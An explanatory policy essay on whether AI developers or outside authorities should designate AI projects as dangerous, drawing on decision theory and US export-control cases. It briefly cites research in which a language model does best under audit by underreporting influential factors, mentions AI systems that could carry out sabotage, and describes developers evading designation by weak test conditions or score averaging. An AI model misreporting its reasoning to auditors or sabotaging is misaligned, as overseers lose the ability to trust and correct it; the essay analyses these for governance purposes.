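# Who should decide which AI projects count as dangerous: developers or outside authorities

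## What it means to designate an AI project as dangerous

Rules for dangerous technology cover only some projects, and designation is the decision that a particular project, model or item belongs to a regulated category of danger. In artificial intelligence (AI), the companies that build the models have mostly made this decision themselves. Several publish a frontier safety policy, a document that sets capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a stated level of ability, such as substantial help with building a biological weapon, at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards. The company that writes the thresholds usually also tests its own models against them and announces the results.

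In 2026 the US government began to overrule those answers. Executive Order 14409 of June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), makes the director of the National Security Agency responsible for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models" because of their hacking ability. Ten days later a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to shut off two models that it had already tested and released. By July, according to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026), the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The states have interfered less. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these laws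 as holding developers to safety commitments.

Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent and based on technical facts. Since Anthropic accepts outside authority in principle, the disagreement is largely about who should make which parts of the decision, and those parts need to be considered separately.

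### Five tasks inside one decision

Somebody must first define the category, and governments and researchers have not agreed on a definition. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* lists "dual-use foundation models" (those with both legitimate and seriously harmful uses), the European Union's "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and the "frontier models" that researchers and companies refer to, and warns that these terms are not synonyms. The NSA's category covers only cyber ability, so it would exclude a model that hacked poorly but could design a pathogen.

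The next step is to set a threshold for how much of the dangerous ability is enough. Anthropic's frontier safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), includes a threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred specialists whom such a project would otherwise have to recruit. Whoever sets the threshold can change a model's status without changing the model. Anthropic revised this threshold in May 2026 to make it "better track the threat model of concern".

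The third task is measurement, which for an AI model means running tests. The fourth is applying the threshold to the results. This is clerical work if the threshold is numerical, but if it is phrased like Anthropic's, two competent people can read the same test results and disagree. Finally, somebody may hear appeals from developers who dispute a label or from outsiders who think a project should have been given one.

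| Task | Anthropic's own policy | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Define the category | The company; its board approves changes | The President, who named cyber ability |
| Set the threshold | The company; its board approves changes | The NSA director, after consulting other officials |
| Measure the model | The company, with some outside testing | Federal agencies, using classified benchmarks |
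| Apply the threshold | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The NSA director |
| Hear appeals | Nobody outside the company | Nobody named in the order |

To appeal, a developer also needs to know about the decision and the grounds for it. Under the order, agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate" (Breaking Defense, 2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the administration completed the framework for carrying out the order in August but did not release it. In October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), the public still did not know which models were on the covered list. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes, as a compromise, keeping the benchmarks secret but publishing a simple screen based on computing power or capability, so that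 developers at least know whether they are under review.

Experts seem to oppose letting AI companies alone set the thresholds for danger, but they are fairly open to companies checking whether a model has exceeded them. In autumn 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked 166 experts to rate statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025). Having AI companies alone set thresholds scored −1.43, the lowest of all 98 statements. Governments alone scored −0.42, and panels of many stakeholders scored 1.08. For verifying whether a model has exceeded a threshold, accredited third parties scored highest at 1.28, while companies themselves scored 0.79. These are opinions, mostly from one network of policy experts, and don't measure how well any arrangement performs.

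A developer can affect whether its model is designated dangerous even if its only role is to run the test. Suppose a developer builds a model called Heron. A legislature has defined the dangerous category as models that give substantial help with biological weapons. An agency has set the threshold at 50 percent on a fixed set of laboratory questions and compares each reported score with it, and a court hears appeals. The developer allows Heron one attempt per question, a short time to reason and no search tools, and Heron scores 38 percent. The agency applies its rule correctly and leaves Heron out of the category. With longer reasoning, search tools and the best of ten attempts, Heron would have scored 61 percent. Both scores are accurate for their test conditions, but the court has no error to correct because only the 38 percent score is on file.

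Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, note that since OpenAI released its o1 model in September 2024, leading models have done reliably better on many tasks when given more reasoning time. An agency could account for this by writing the test conditions into its rule. That would take part of the measuring task away from the developer, but the agency would have to rewrite the conditions whenever methods change.

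Replacing the test with a count of arithmetic operations does not remove the problem. Suppose the rule covers any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. Heron's main training run took 8.2 × 10^25 and its later refinement took 1.3 × 10^25, for a total of 9.5 × 10^25, just under the threshold. Generating artificial training data for Heron took another 0.7 × 10^25, and including it brings the total to 1.02 × 10^26, just over the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan list artificial data, restarted runs and failed experiments among the items a rule would have to settle, and they expect companies to exploit whatever the rule leaves open.

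### Who can hold the tasks

In self-designation, the party that builds or owns a project decides whether it counts as dangerous. In external designation, a body outside the developer decides, such as an agency, a court or an independent panel. A developer that takes outside advice but makes the decision itself is still self-designating. OpenAI consults external experts to work out how its models might cause severe harm, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks (2025)* gave the company only 25 percent for third-party validation because the final approval is internal.

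Most real arrangements divide the decision between developers and outside authorities. In one, the developer proposes a classification and an authority confirms or rejects it. The authority sees every case but relies on a file the developer wrote. Executive Order 14409 contains a similar but weak and voluntary process, in which a developer may ask the government whether a model still in development meets the definition.

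An automatic rule removes judgement from the individual case. The usual example is a compute threshold, which classifies models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them; the European Union's AI Act sets it at 10^25. Somebody still has to use judgement to choose the number and keep it current. According to the Center for Data Innovation, the European Commission can amend the EU's thresholds itself, whereas California's SB 53 requires only that officials reassess the definition every year.

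A third-party assessor, paid by the developer or by somebody else, can take over the measuring, and perhaps the application too. *Frontier AI Auditing (2026)* proposes rigorous audits of this kind for the leading companies. How much such an assessor really decides depends on who picks it and whether its findings bind anyone. Anthropic chooses the outside reviewers of its risk reports, with the approval of a trust that belongs to its own governance structure. The reviewers publish comments, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer keep the final say. Moreover, a full outside review becomes compulsory only if Anthropic has itself concluded that a model crosses its threshold for automating AI research, and has also cut significant material from the public report. Short of a request from the trust, then, the outside check waits for a self-designation. (The same policy, oddly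 enough, recommends that third parties should eventually decide which developers across the industry must argue for the safety of their systems, and whether the arguments are good enough.)

Under a call-in power, the developer classifies its projects by default, but an authority may take over the designation of a case that the developer has classified or has not reported. The "is informed" letter in US export control is one such power. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the Commerce Department can use it to tell a single company, in writing and in confidence, that it now needs a licence for something. The June order against Anthropic took this form. A call-in power takes few resources to run because the authority looks only at the cases it notices, but if it overlooks a dangerous project, nothing alerts it to the mistake.

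Another hybrid puts the developers into a self-regulatory organisation whose rules legally bind its members. Of the arrangements here, it provides most fully for appeals. Members could appeal to a supervising agency and then to a federal court, according to Lawfare, which describes the idea as under active consideration in the executive branch.

### The label, the safeguards and the permission

Designating a model places it in a category. Which safeguards apply and whether the developer may proceed are separate decisions. Executive Order 14409 formally separates them by letting the NSA director label a model while expressly authorising no licence or preclearance requirement. The developer of a covered model may choose whether to offer the government up to 30 days of early access. Breaking Defense quotes Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, contrasting that choice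 with the label itself, "Being labeled a 'covered frontier model' isn't voluntary at all."

The separation can weaken in practice. In late June, OpenAI restricted the launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that no company would treat such a request as optional after seeing what happened to Anthropic. This is an inference about companies' motives, but a plausible one.

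Developers' policies also separate the "dangerous" label from its consequences. For each threshold, Anthropic now publishes one set of safeguards that it plans to apply and a more ambitious set that it recommends to the whole industry but will not promise to follow alone. Schuett and colleagues found that experts also give different weight to different consequences. Using capability thresholds to trigger extra safeguards scored 1.21, while using them to decide whether to pause development scored only 0.50.

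Inconsistent terminology makes designating a project as dangerous harder than it needs to be. Schuett and colleagues define a capability threshold by a model's abilities together with adequate safeguards, but acknowledge that others define it by abilities alone. Defining it by abilities alone is safer, because if safeguards count, a developer could report that a model with a dangerous ability is below the threshold merely because it trusts its filters.

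### What the label attaches to

A rule can designate a training run, a model's weights, a deployed product, a research project or a whole company as dangerous. Which of these it designates largely determines who has the information needed to judge the danger.

A training run is the earliest target for designation. The developer knows the planned data and methods, and the data centre's operator can see roughly how much computing the run uses, but nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. Any designation at this stage has to be precautionary, made because danger cannot be ruled out, without a finding that it is present. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines frontier models to include those that "could" have dangerous capabilities as well as those that do, since many of the precautions it proposes would be taken before anyone can tell whether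 a model has them.

Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and together with the model's design they make up the whole working model. Anybody with enough computers can test published weights, but outsiders can test unpublished ones only on the developer's terms. A deployed product combines weights with filters, tools and usage limits. It is easier to reach because every customer can probe it, but its good behaviour may come from the filters, so *Frontier AI Auditing* covers whole systems as well as models. The distinction can also matter in law. Someone who sends Claude a question gets an answer but never sees the weights, and the Harvard Law Review essay doubts that this amounts to an "export" of anything.

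An inspector could not assess some dangers from a model's weights and the product alone. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers AI systems that have wide access to sensitive assets and that people rely on so heavily that the systems could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic results. The company expects this threshold to apply mainly inside AI companies in the near term. Whether a model meets it depends on how a company's staff use the model, which only that company knows.

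The danger of a research project may lie in its purpose. Anderljung and colleagues cite researchers who asked a drug-discovery system for the most toxic molecules it could find and got over 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. The software was an ordinary research tool until the researchers reversed its goal. A rule about models would have missed this project, but the people planning the experiment could have flagged it in advance.

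Ball and Ramakrishnan would designate companies rather than individual models, possibly based on yearly spending on AI research. Accountants can check that figure, and a spending threshold would cover perhaps five to ten American firms. This approach would include small but capable models such as OpenAI's o1-mini, which almost certainly fell below the proposed compute thresholds, and matters that belong to no single model, such as the protection of trade secrets. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence (2025)* also favours designating companies over models, but warns that the regulated firms could capture their regulator. Designating a company establishes who must answer questions, but somebody still has to decide which of its projects are dangerous.

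### Four regimes to compare

Under US export controls, a company checks its own product against a government list of controlled items and faces penalties if it misclassifies it. The government can also send the company an "is informed" letter telling it that an export requires a license.

In biosafety, the researcher proposes a containment level for an experiment, and a committee at the institution reviews the proposal. Governments separately list the pathogens that require special controls.

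Under state secrecy rules, only government officials with delegated authority may make the initial decision to classify information. Contractors who later work with the information carry its marking forward.

The fourth and newest regime consists of capability thresholds that AI developers set for themselves. The developer is responsible for nearly every task, and an outside body takes part mostly by invitation or, since June 2026, by order.

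The older regimes rely on lists, which is where the comparison with AI is weakest. A laboratory can identify a pathogen from its genetic sequence and check whether it is listed, and an exporter can compare a missile's range with the listed figure. A model's abilities can't be determined from its weights in this way. People have to test for them, and a poor test may miss them. Anderljung and colleagues add that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and that new techniques can enhance a model after its release, so even a correct assessment may become outdated. Export controls also have no current list entry for model weights. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the category that would have covered them was part of a rule that the Trump administration rescinded in May 2025.

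Biosafety review is the closest comparison for projects that no existing list covers. When a researcher proposes to alter a virus, reviewers have to judge an organism that does not exist yet, much as a regulator has to judge an unfinished AI model. Secrecy rules are a poor fit because governments mostly classify information that they produced or paid for, and so already hold. An unreleased AI model is held by a company, and under Executive Order 14409 the government can examine it before release only if the company consents. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part.

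## Two kinds of error and why the decision-maker's incentives matter

Whoever decides which AI projects count as dangerous will sometimes make one of two kinds of error. Under-classification puts a project in a lower danger category than the rule requires, so a dangerous project goes ahead without the safeguards. Over-classification puts a project in too high a category, which causes needless delay and expense for a safe project. With the same information, a decision-maker can usually reduce one kind of error only by making more of the other, so the right balance depends on how much harm each does.

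### A cut-off for designation

Suppose a project has probability p of being dangerous. Let C_o be the cost of wrongly designating a safe project, and C_u the cost of wrongly clearing a dangerous one. Designating the project has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_o, because this mistake is possible only if the project is safe. Clearing it has an expected cost of p × C_u. Designation is therefore the cheaper choice when

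p > C_o / (C_o + C_u).

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the same cut-off from a more general table that also assigns values to correct decisions. Medicine has an equivalent rule for when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain, although Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, acknowledge that doctors' decisions often differ greatly from it.

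As an invented example, suppose wrongly designating a safe project as dangerous costs society $50 million, and wrongly clearing a dangerous one costs $5 billion. Society should then designate any project whose chance of being dangerous is above 50 / 5,050, or about 1 percent, even if the project is 95 percent likely to be safe. Similarly, Elkan notes that it can be rational to refuse a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate.

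The decision-maker's losses differ from society's. A developer might pay the full $50 million for a delay but bear only $100 million of the harm, since most of it falls on others. An official might lose the equivalent of $1 million from a needless delay and $500 million from the blame after a disaster. The table applies their cut-offs to two projects, with a 5 percent and a 0.5 percent chance of being dangerous.

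| Whose costs | Wrong designation | Wrong clearance | Cut-off | 5% project | 0.5% project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $50 million | $5 billion | 1% | Designate | Clear |
| Developer | $50 million | $100 million | 33% | Clear | Clear |
| Official | $1 million | $500 million | 0.2% | Designate | Designate |

The developer and the official both judge the probabilities correctly here. The developer clears the 5 percent project to save $47.5 million, but this exposes society to $250 million of expected harm, a net loss of about $200 million. The official designates the 0.5 percent project, spending about $50 million to avert $25 million of expected harm. The developer's mistake costs about eight times as much, but the official's caution costs society more in total if low-risk projects outnumber the riskier ones by more than about eight to one.

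The costs also have to match the meaning of "dangerous". Suppose "dangerous" means that a model has a certain ability. Suppose also that one in a hundred dangerous models that are cleared leads to catastrophe, and that a catastrophe costs $500 billion. A wrong clearance then costs $5 billion on average, as above. An analyst who instead takes "dangerous" to mean "will cause a catastrophe" would give the 5 percent project a probability of only 0.05 percent. The analyst must then use the full $500 billion, which lowers the cut-off to 0.01 percent, so designation is still the right choice. An analyst who combined the 0.05 percent with the $5 billion would count the same uncertainty twice and wrongly clear the project. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn of double counting in medicine, where doctors sometimes define a disease by the outcome that treatment should prevent.

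### Who pays for which mistake

The official's figures exaggerate a pattern that drug regulators recognise. When a regulator approves a harmful drug, investigators can look for victims. *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) gives the example of Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck withdrew in 2004 and that an epidemiologist at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) linked to 27,000 to 55,000 deaths. One critic of the agency attributed over 10,000 deaths a year to the late arrival of a heart drug, but Carpenter and Ting note that this estimate lacked a rigorous method and that they knew of no replication. *The risks of risk aversion in drug regulation* (2013), by Eichler, Bloechl-Daum and colleagues, some of whom are current or former European and British regulators, also describes the harm from missing drugs as less apparent. BioCentury's *EMA officials say regulators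 may be too risk averse* reports that the group thinks agencies can be too cautious because they want to avoid highly publicised side effects.

Officials don't always lean towards caution, though. Leaver (2007), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, models public-spirited officials who dislike criticism and so make whatever decision keeps interest groups quiet and mistakes hidden. If that is right, an official's bias depends on who complains. Prendergast (2003), in *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency*, adds that when an agency relies on complaints to supervise its staff, the staff have a reason to give in to the people they deal with. AI developers are few and well organised, while most of the people a dangerous model could harm don't know they are at risk. If developers could make a delay cost the official $250 million, the official's cut-off would rise to 250 / 750, or 33 percent,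 the same as the developer's.

Deadlines can push in the same direction without lobbying. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees to the FDA, which in return rules on standard applications within 12 months and priority ones within six. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) reports that Carpenter blames this law for flaws in US drug review more than he blames greedy manufacturers or inept officials.

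A developer's costs vary too. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that has verifiable evidence of a hazard. A warning helps defenders prepare, but it also hints at the laboratory's progress, and a rival may respond by investing sooner. More advanced laboratories lose more from this, so they withhold warnings more often. This result is theoretical, but a public designation could reveal the same information. If that cost the developer in the table another $50 million, its cut-off would rise from 33 to 50 percent. Ding finds that adding a confidential channel can make rivals less likely to react to each warning.

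A decision-maker needs good information as well as good incentives. An official might weigh the two kinds of error exactly as society does but be unable to tell projects apart. If ten of 100 projects have a 5 percent chance of being dangerous and the other ninety have a 0.5 percent chance, the average is 0.95 percent. That is just under the cut-off, so the official clears them all, as the developer would have. Developers know their own unreleased models best, but *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that they too lack some of the necessary knowledge, because they can't fully anticipate the external risks of what they build. It cites government testing in the UK and the US that found safety problems before release, which the developers then fixed.

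### What an imperfect test adds

If 20 of 1,000 projects are dangerous, a test that catches 80 percent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest will catch 16, miss 4 and raise 49 false alarms. About three-quarters of the flagged projects will be safe, because safe projects are so much more common. If the test's designers had tried it on a batch in which half the projects were dangerous, 94 percent of its flags would have been correct. Anyone who then uses the test on a regulator's caseload needs to convert its probabilities to the new base rate (the share of all cases that are truly dangerous), and Elkan gives a formula for doing so.

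A flagged project has a 25 percent chance of being dangerous, and an unflagged one has a chance of about 0.4 percent. Society's cut-off of 1 percent lies between the two, so society should designate flagged projects as dangerous and clear unflagged ones. The developer, with a cut-off of 33 percent, would clear even the flagged projects, while the official, with a cut-off of 0.2 percent, would designate even the unflagged ones. The test result would not change either one's decision. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) makes a similar point about doctors, who should order a test only when its result could change what they do.

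Errors from acting on the test would cost society about $22 billion. Designating all 1,000 projects as dangerous would cost $49 billion, and clearing them all would cost $100 billion.

A developer can also design a product around the test. Suppose a rule designates any service that scores above 40 percent on either biology or hacking questions. One model scores 60 percent on biology and 10 percent on hacking, and another has the opposite scores. A service that sends each question to one of them at random averages 35 percent on both and avoids designation. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, prove that a rule can exclude every non-compliant provider and admit every compliant one only if any random mixture of non-compliant systems also counts as non-compliant. Checklists of several criteria typically fail this condition. The regulator can also ban the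 mixtures, but that excludes some compliant providers.

### Dangerous projects that nobody submits

So far the authority has seen all 1,000 projects. Suppose instead that developers never submit half of the dangerous ones.

| | Developers submit everything | Developers withhold half the dangerous projects |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous projects tested | 20 | 10 |
| Caught | 16 | 8 |
| Missed by the test | 4 | 2 |
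| Never submitted | 0 | 10 |
| False alarms | 49 | 49 |
| Miss rate among submitted projects | 20% | 20% |
| True miss rate | 20% | 60% |

Twelve dangerous projects now go ahead instead of four, although the test misses the same share of the dangerous projects the authority reviews. False alarms rise from 75 to 86 percent of all flags, so the authority may look overcautious and come under pressure to relax the test.

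Economists have studied regulators that see only what firms choose to submit, mostly with drug approval in mind. In Carpenter and Ting's model, a firm knows more than the regulator about its product, and the regulator has the higher standard. The firm can run up to two public experiments, and at each stage it submits the product, continues or gives up. Because experiments and applications cost money, the regulator can deter firms from submitting the worst products. But it can't screen out those just below its standard, which it often can't distinguish from slightly better ones. It accepts some of these products and rejects others, making both kinds of error. A regulator that knew what the firm knew and could run its own experiments would make neither error.

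Carpenter and Ting found that firms had submitted only 2,789, or 16.7 percent, of 16,723 drugs with reliable records of clinical development. Because firms select which drugs to submit, the approvals of submitted drugs are a poor guide to how the FDA would have handled the rest.

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) shows how the stakes determine who applies for approval. A company pays $10 million for a trial that approves 5 percent of ineffective drugs and 80 percent of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug expects to lose $5 million and doesn't apply. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company expects to gain $40 million by applying. With 20 ineffective drugs for each effective one, 56 percent of approved drugs would then be ineffective, even though the test has not changed. To deter companies with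 ineffective drugs, the regulator would have to push the false approval rate below 1 percent, the ratio of the trial's cost to the value of approval. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends this to firms that can monitor results and stop the trial whenever they like, and describes the reward schemes under which applying with an ineffective drug is still unprofitable. An AI developer that can rerun a test until it gets the score it wants has the same opportunity.

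A regulator can also misread its own record. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) separates a regulator's mistakes on products that firms submit from the loss of good products that firms never submit because the standard deters them. If the regulator relaxes its standard, more firms with good products apply. Many of these products are only slightly better than existing ones and fail the test. The rejection rate among good products submitted can therefore rise even as fewer good products are lost overall.

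These models don't fit designation in one respect. A drug that nobody submits never reaches the market, so Hossain and colleagues can count the harm from unsubmitted bad products as zero. A dangerous AI project that nobody submits still goes ahead, so an authority has to make failing to submit expensive. For the 5 percent project, designation costs the developer an expected $47.5 million and clearing it costs only $5 million, so the expected fine would have to make up the $42.5 million difference. If the authority finds one undeclared project in ten, the fine must exceed $425 million.

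Finding undeclared projects means searching where nobody has reported anything. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) describes a similar problem on a small scale, in which a language model reports how much each factor influenced its answer. If auditors check factors in proportion to their reported importance, the model does best by reporting no influential factors. Rewarding it for each reported factor encourages it to exaggerate the importance of irrelevant ones. The paper proposes a minimum audit rate that doesn't depend on the reports.

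### Measuring misclassification

Counting mistakes requires knowing the right answers, and every available method of finding them for dangerous projects is biased. One method is blind re-rating, in which new reviewers classify the same projects without seeing the original labels. It takes little effort and shows whether reviewers are consistent. But reviewers who share a false assumption will agree with each other, and they can't correct for information missing from the file. Anyone who saw only the 38 percent score for Heron, the invented model tested under weak conditions, would clear it again. High agreement is also weak evidence of accuracy when dangerous projects are rare, since a reviewer who cleared all 1,000 projects without reading them would be right about 980.

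A random audit selects projects by lottery, including ones the authority has cleared, and investigates them more deeply. This is the best of the measures for estimating an overall error rate, but only if the list of projects is complete, and undeclared projects are missing from it. Detecting rare errors also requires a large sample. In the base-rate example, the test clears 935 projects, four of which are dangerous. An audit of 100 of them has about a 64 percent chance of finding none of the four, even if the auditors never make a mistake. Bullock's *A Theory and Empirical Examination of Bureaucratic Errors* uses payment errors in US federal programmes and audit data to study government mistakes. Payment auditors can check a case against the eligibility rules, whereas auditors of an AI model have to run another imperfect test.

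Researchers can instead wait to see which projects cause harm, but most under-classified projects may never cause any. If one dangerous project in a hundred leads to catastrophe, there is a 96 percent chance that none of the four the test missed will. Successful safeguards also make correct designations look unnecessary by preventing harm.

The measured error rate also depends on which harm is counted. Carpenter and Ting used three signs that the FDA had approved a bad drug. Of 196 drugs approved between 1976 and 1985, half later needed serious changes to their labels. In a more recent sample of 1,071, 6.1 percent had been withdrawn in at least one other highly developed country, and 2.9 percent had failed to enter five or more such countries. The samples differ, but with rates from 3 to 50 percent, people could easily disagree about how often the FDA approves bad drugs. Carpenter and Ting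 didn't attempt a similar count of wrongful rejections, because it is almost impossible to identify a good drug that every country turned down.

A high reversal rate on appeal doesn't mean that an authority over-classifies often, because developers choose which designations to appeal. Suppose an authority designates 1,000 projects as dangerous and gets 50 of them wrong, an error rate of 5 percent. Appeals are expensive, so developers appeal 40 of the 50 wrong designations but only 10 of the 950 correct ones. A panel that never makes mistakes reverses 40 of the 50 appeals, or 80 percent. If developers appealed every designation, the reversal rate would be 5 percent. The reversal rate can also understate the error rate if developers with good cases can't afford to appeal, or if the panel defers too readily to the authority. Reversals are almost no help in measuring under-classification unless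 outsiders can appeal too, because a developer has no reason to appeal when the authority wrongly clears its project.

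## Export controls: the exporter classifies and answers for mistakes

Under US export controls, the government defines the categories and sets the thresholds, and the exporter measures its own product against them. Often no official sees the exporter's classification before the goods leave the country, and the exporter is liable even for an honest mistake.

### From a product to a classification number

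The exporter first works out which agency has jurisdiction. The State Department controls weapons and other defence articles, which it lists on the US Munitions List. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls most other sensitive goods, software and technology, including dual-use items. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Department of Energy control certain nuclear items. If Commerce has jurisdiction, the exporter looks for the item on the Commerce Control List, where every entry has an Export Control Classification Number.

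*Export Jurisdiction and Classification*, a guide from AUECO, an association of university export officers, gives the example of a general-purpose analog-to-digital converter, a device that turns an electrical signal into numbers. The converter has a resolution of 16 bits and produces more than 65 million readings per second. If its maker checks the Munitions List and finds nothing that describes it, the maker then turns to the Commerce list, where the converter's number was 3A001.a.5.a.5 at the time of the guide.

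| Part of the number | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 3 | Electronics |
| A | Systems, equipment and components |
| 001 | National security is the reason for control |
| a.5.a.5 | The paragraph for converters of this resolution and speed |

Whether the maker needs a licence depends on the destination as well as the number, because national security controls apply to nearly all countries and anti-terrorism controls to only a handful. A slower converter might fall outside this paragraph. If it didn't meet the technical description of any other entry, it would belong to EAR99, the residual class for low-sensitivity items, which often need no licence.

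An exporter in doubt can ask Commerce for a formal classification. If it is unsure which agency's rules apply, it can ask State for a commodity jurisdiction ruling, which AUECO says takes about 60 days. Neither request is compulsory. BIS's *Export Management & Compliance Program Audit Module* (2011), a self-audit form for exporters, asks whether a technical expert in the company classifies its items, who has the authority to decide, and when the company will send a case to the government.

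Exporters can misclassify products even when the control list is technical. According to Mondaq's *Product Misclassification Results In Laser Manufacturer Settling With BIS*, Photonics shipped 25 laser systems to China in December 2014 classified as EAR99. They belonged under 6A005.b.6.b, an entry with national security controls, and needed a licence. Photonics had not asked Commerce to classify them.

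### How often exporters classify too low

Official figures give only a rough idea of how common such mistakes are. BIS's *Trends in Voluntary Self-Disclosures Related to Academia* (2024) covers ten years of violations that universities reported themselves. At least a dozen reports concerned unlicensed exports of chemicals, microorganisms or toxins, including vials of Dengue-2 virus, and confusion over classification often contributed. Researchers who didn't know the control list could misclassify a virus even though they presumably knew more about it than any official did.

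The other reports mostly concerned different rules, such as those on sharing controlled technology with foreign students. In total, about 41 reports of all types came from American academia in ten years. Universities may rarely break the rules, or they may rarely notice or admit it when they do. The reports don't show which is true, because they include neither correct exports nor unreported violations.

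Officials check few exports themselves. According to *Export Controls* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, BIS processed 37,943 licence applications in fiscal year 2023 and carried out 1,509 end-use checks, which look at who is using the goods and how. That is about one check for every 25 applications. The share of all exports checked must be far smaller, because the applications exclude everything exporters decided they could ship without a licence, which would usually include a product wrongly classified as EAR99. End-use checks are also a poor way to catch a wrong classification, because their purpose is to verify the user.

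BIS also made 3,411 determinations that year about whether a particular transaction needed a licence. These are closer to a check on exporters' decisions, but GAO's table doesn't show how many went against the exporter, so the figure can't be used to calculate an error rate.

Official rulings have become rarer. Between fiscal years 2013 and 2023, the number of classification requests BIS processed fell from 5,577 to 3,700, and the number of jurisdiction requests it reviewed fell from 1,203 to 191. This may be partly because the government has moved some items from State's control to Commerce's, including certain firearms in 2020, which could leave fewer borderline cases. More exporters may also be deciding borderline cases alone.

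### Keysight and the meaning of "directly related"

Keysight Technologies, which makes electronic test equipment, sold software that simulates electronic warfare so that customers can test radar. It had classified this software as EAR99. In November 2017 the State Department told the company that the software might be a munitions item and recommended that it request a ruling.

According to *Lessons for Exporters from DDTC's ITAR Consent Agreement with Keysight Technologies*, an account by the law firm Miller & Chevalier, Keysight submitted the request in January 2018. It still believed its own classification was correct, and it exported the software eight more times while it waited. The destinations included China, for which State's policy is to refuse munitions licences. In April, State ruled that the software was a munitions item. Keysight then changed its classification, reported the earlier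 exports, appealed and lost.

In 2021 Keysight settled 24 alleged violations for $6.6 million, and the State Department suspended $2.5 million of that on condition that the company spend it on compliance. All 24 came from a single classification decision, and 15 involved China or Russia. The exports began in December 2015, almost two years before the department raised its concerns, so even a quick ruling would have come too late for most of them. Keysight told the department it had acted on a "good faith but misguided belief", according to Export Compliance Daily's *DDTC Fines California Company $6.6 Million for ITAR Export Violations* (2021).

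Keysight's belief wasn't obviously unreasonable. The munitions rules cover software "directly related" to a listed article, in this case electronic warfare test sets, but they don't define the phrase. Keysight had to interpret it, whereas the maker of the converter can compare two figures on a data sheet with the list. Anthropic's staff must also interpret a phrase when they ask whether a model could replace a weapons specialist.

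Counting this case as an under-classification also means accepting State's reading of its own rule. State questioned the classification, ruled on it and rejected the appeal, and Keysight settled without admitting or denying the allegations. State may well have been right, but no independent body ruled on the classification.

### FLIR and the applicant's facts

An official ruling can have a different weakness. In 2012 FLIR Systems, which makes thermal cameras, began trying to persuade the government that a new heat-sensing component belonged under the Commerce Department's rules. Officials had generally treated such components as military, and they worried that someone would adapt this one for weapon sights.

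According to BIS's *Settlement Agreement* (2021), in which FLIR admitted the allegations, the company told officials that the part would be "effectively useless" by itself. The reason it gave was that an encrypted "handshake" would let the part work only with FLIR's own camera electronics. When the Defense Department asked for details, FLIR sent a white paper. In October 2013 BIS asked the company to verify the claim, and a senior compliance employee confirmed it. FLIR never succeeded in developing the handshake, and it later produced cameras without it.

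FLIR also wrote that it had designed the component "specifically for insertion into commercial smartphones". Internally, the company was planning other products, including cameras for tiny reconnaissance drones. While officials were still considering the request, FLIR took a pre-production camera to a defence trade show in London. Its first sale of cameras containing the component was to a Norwegian defence customer, for use in drones.

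In December 2013 the government ruled in FLIR's favour and placed the component under 6A002.a.3.f on the Commerce list. The officials had asked good questions, but they relied on FLIR for the answers, just as officials relied on the developer of Heron, the invented AI model, which had run a weak test. The settlement describes a review of the component's technical characteristics and specifications but mentions no test of the handshake on a working part.

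The effect of the false statements is less clear. FLIR reported the inaccuracies itself several years later. The government reconsidered the case and upheld the classification in December 2018, despite continued concerns about what FLIR had told it. The component may therefore have belonged on the Commerce list all along, so the case is better evidence of a flawed process than of a wrong result.

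FLIR paid $307,922 and had to complete two audits. Keysight's penalty for what it described as an honest mistake was about 21 times as large. Different agencies imposed these penalties under different laws, and Keysight's exports went to China and Russia. Still, $307,922 seems a weak deterrent for a company that hopes a favourable ruling will open a new commercial market.

### Caution and delay

There is much less evidence about exporters that classify products too high. An exporter that treats an ordinary product as a munition breaks no rule, so the mistake does not appear in disclosures or enforcement records. It mostly hurts the exporter and its customers, through lost sales and needless licence applications.

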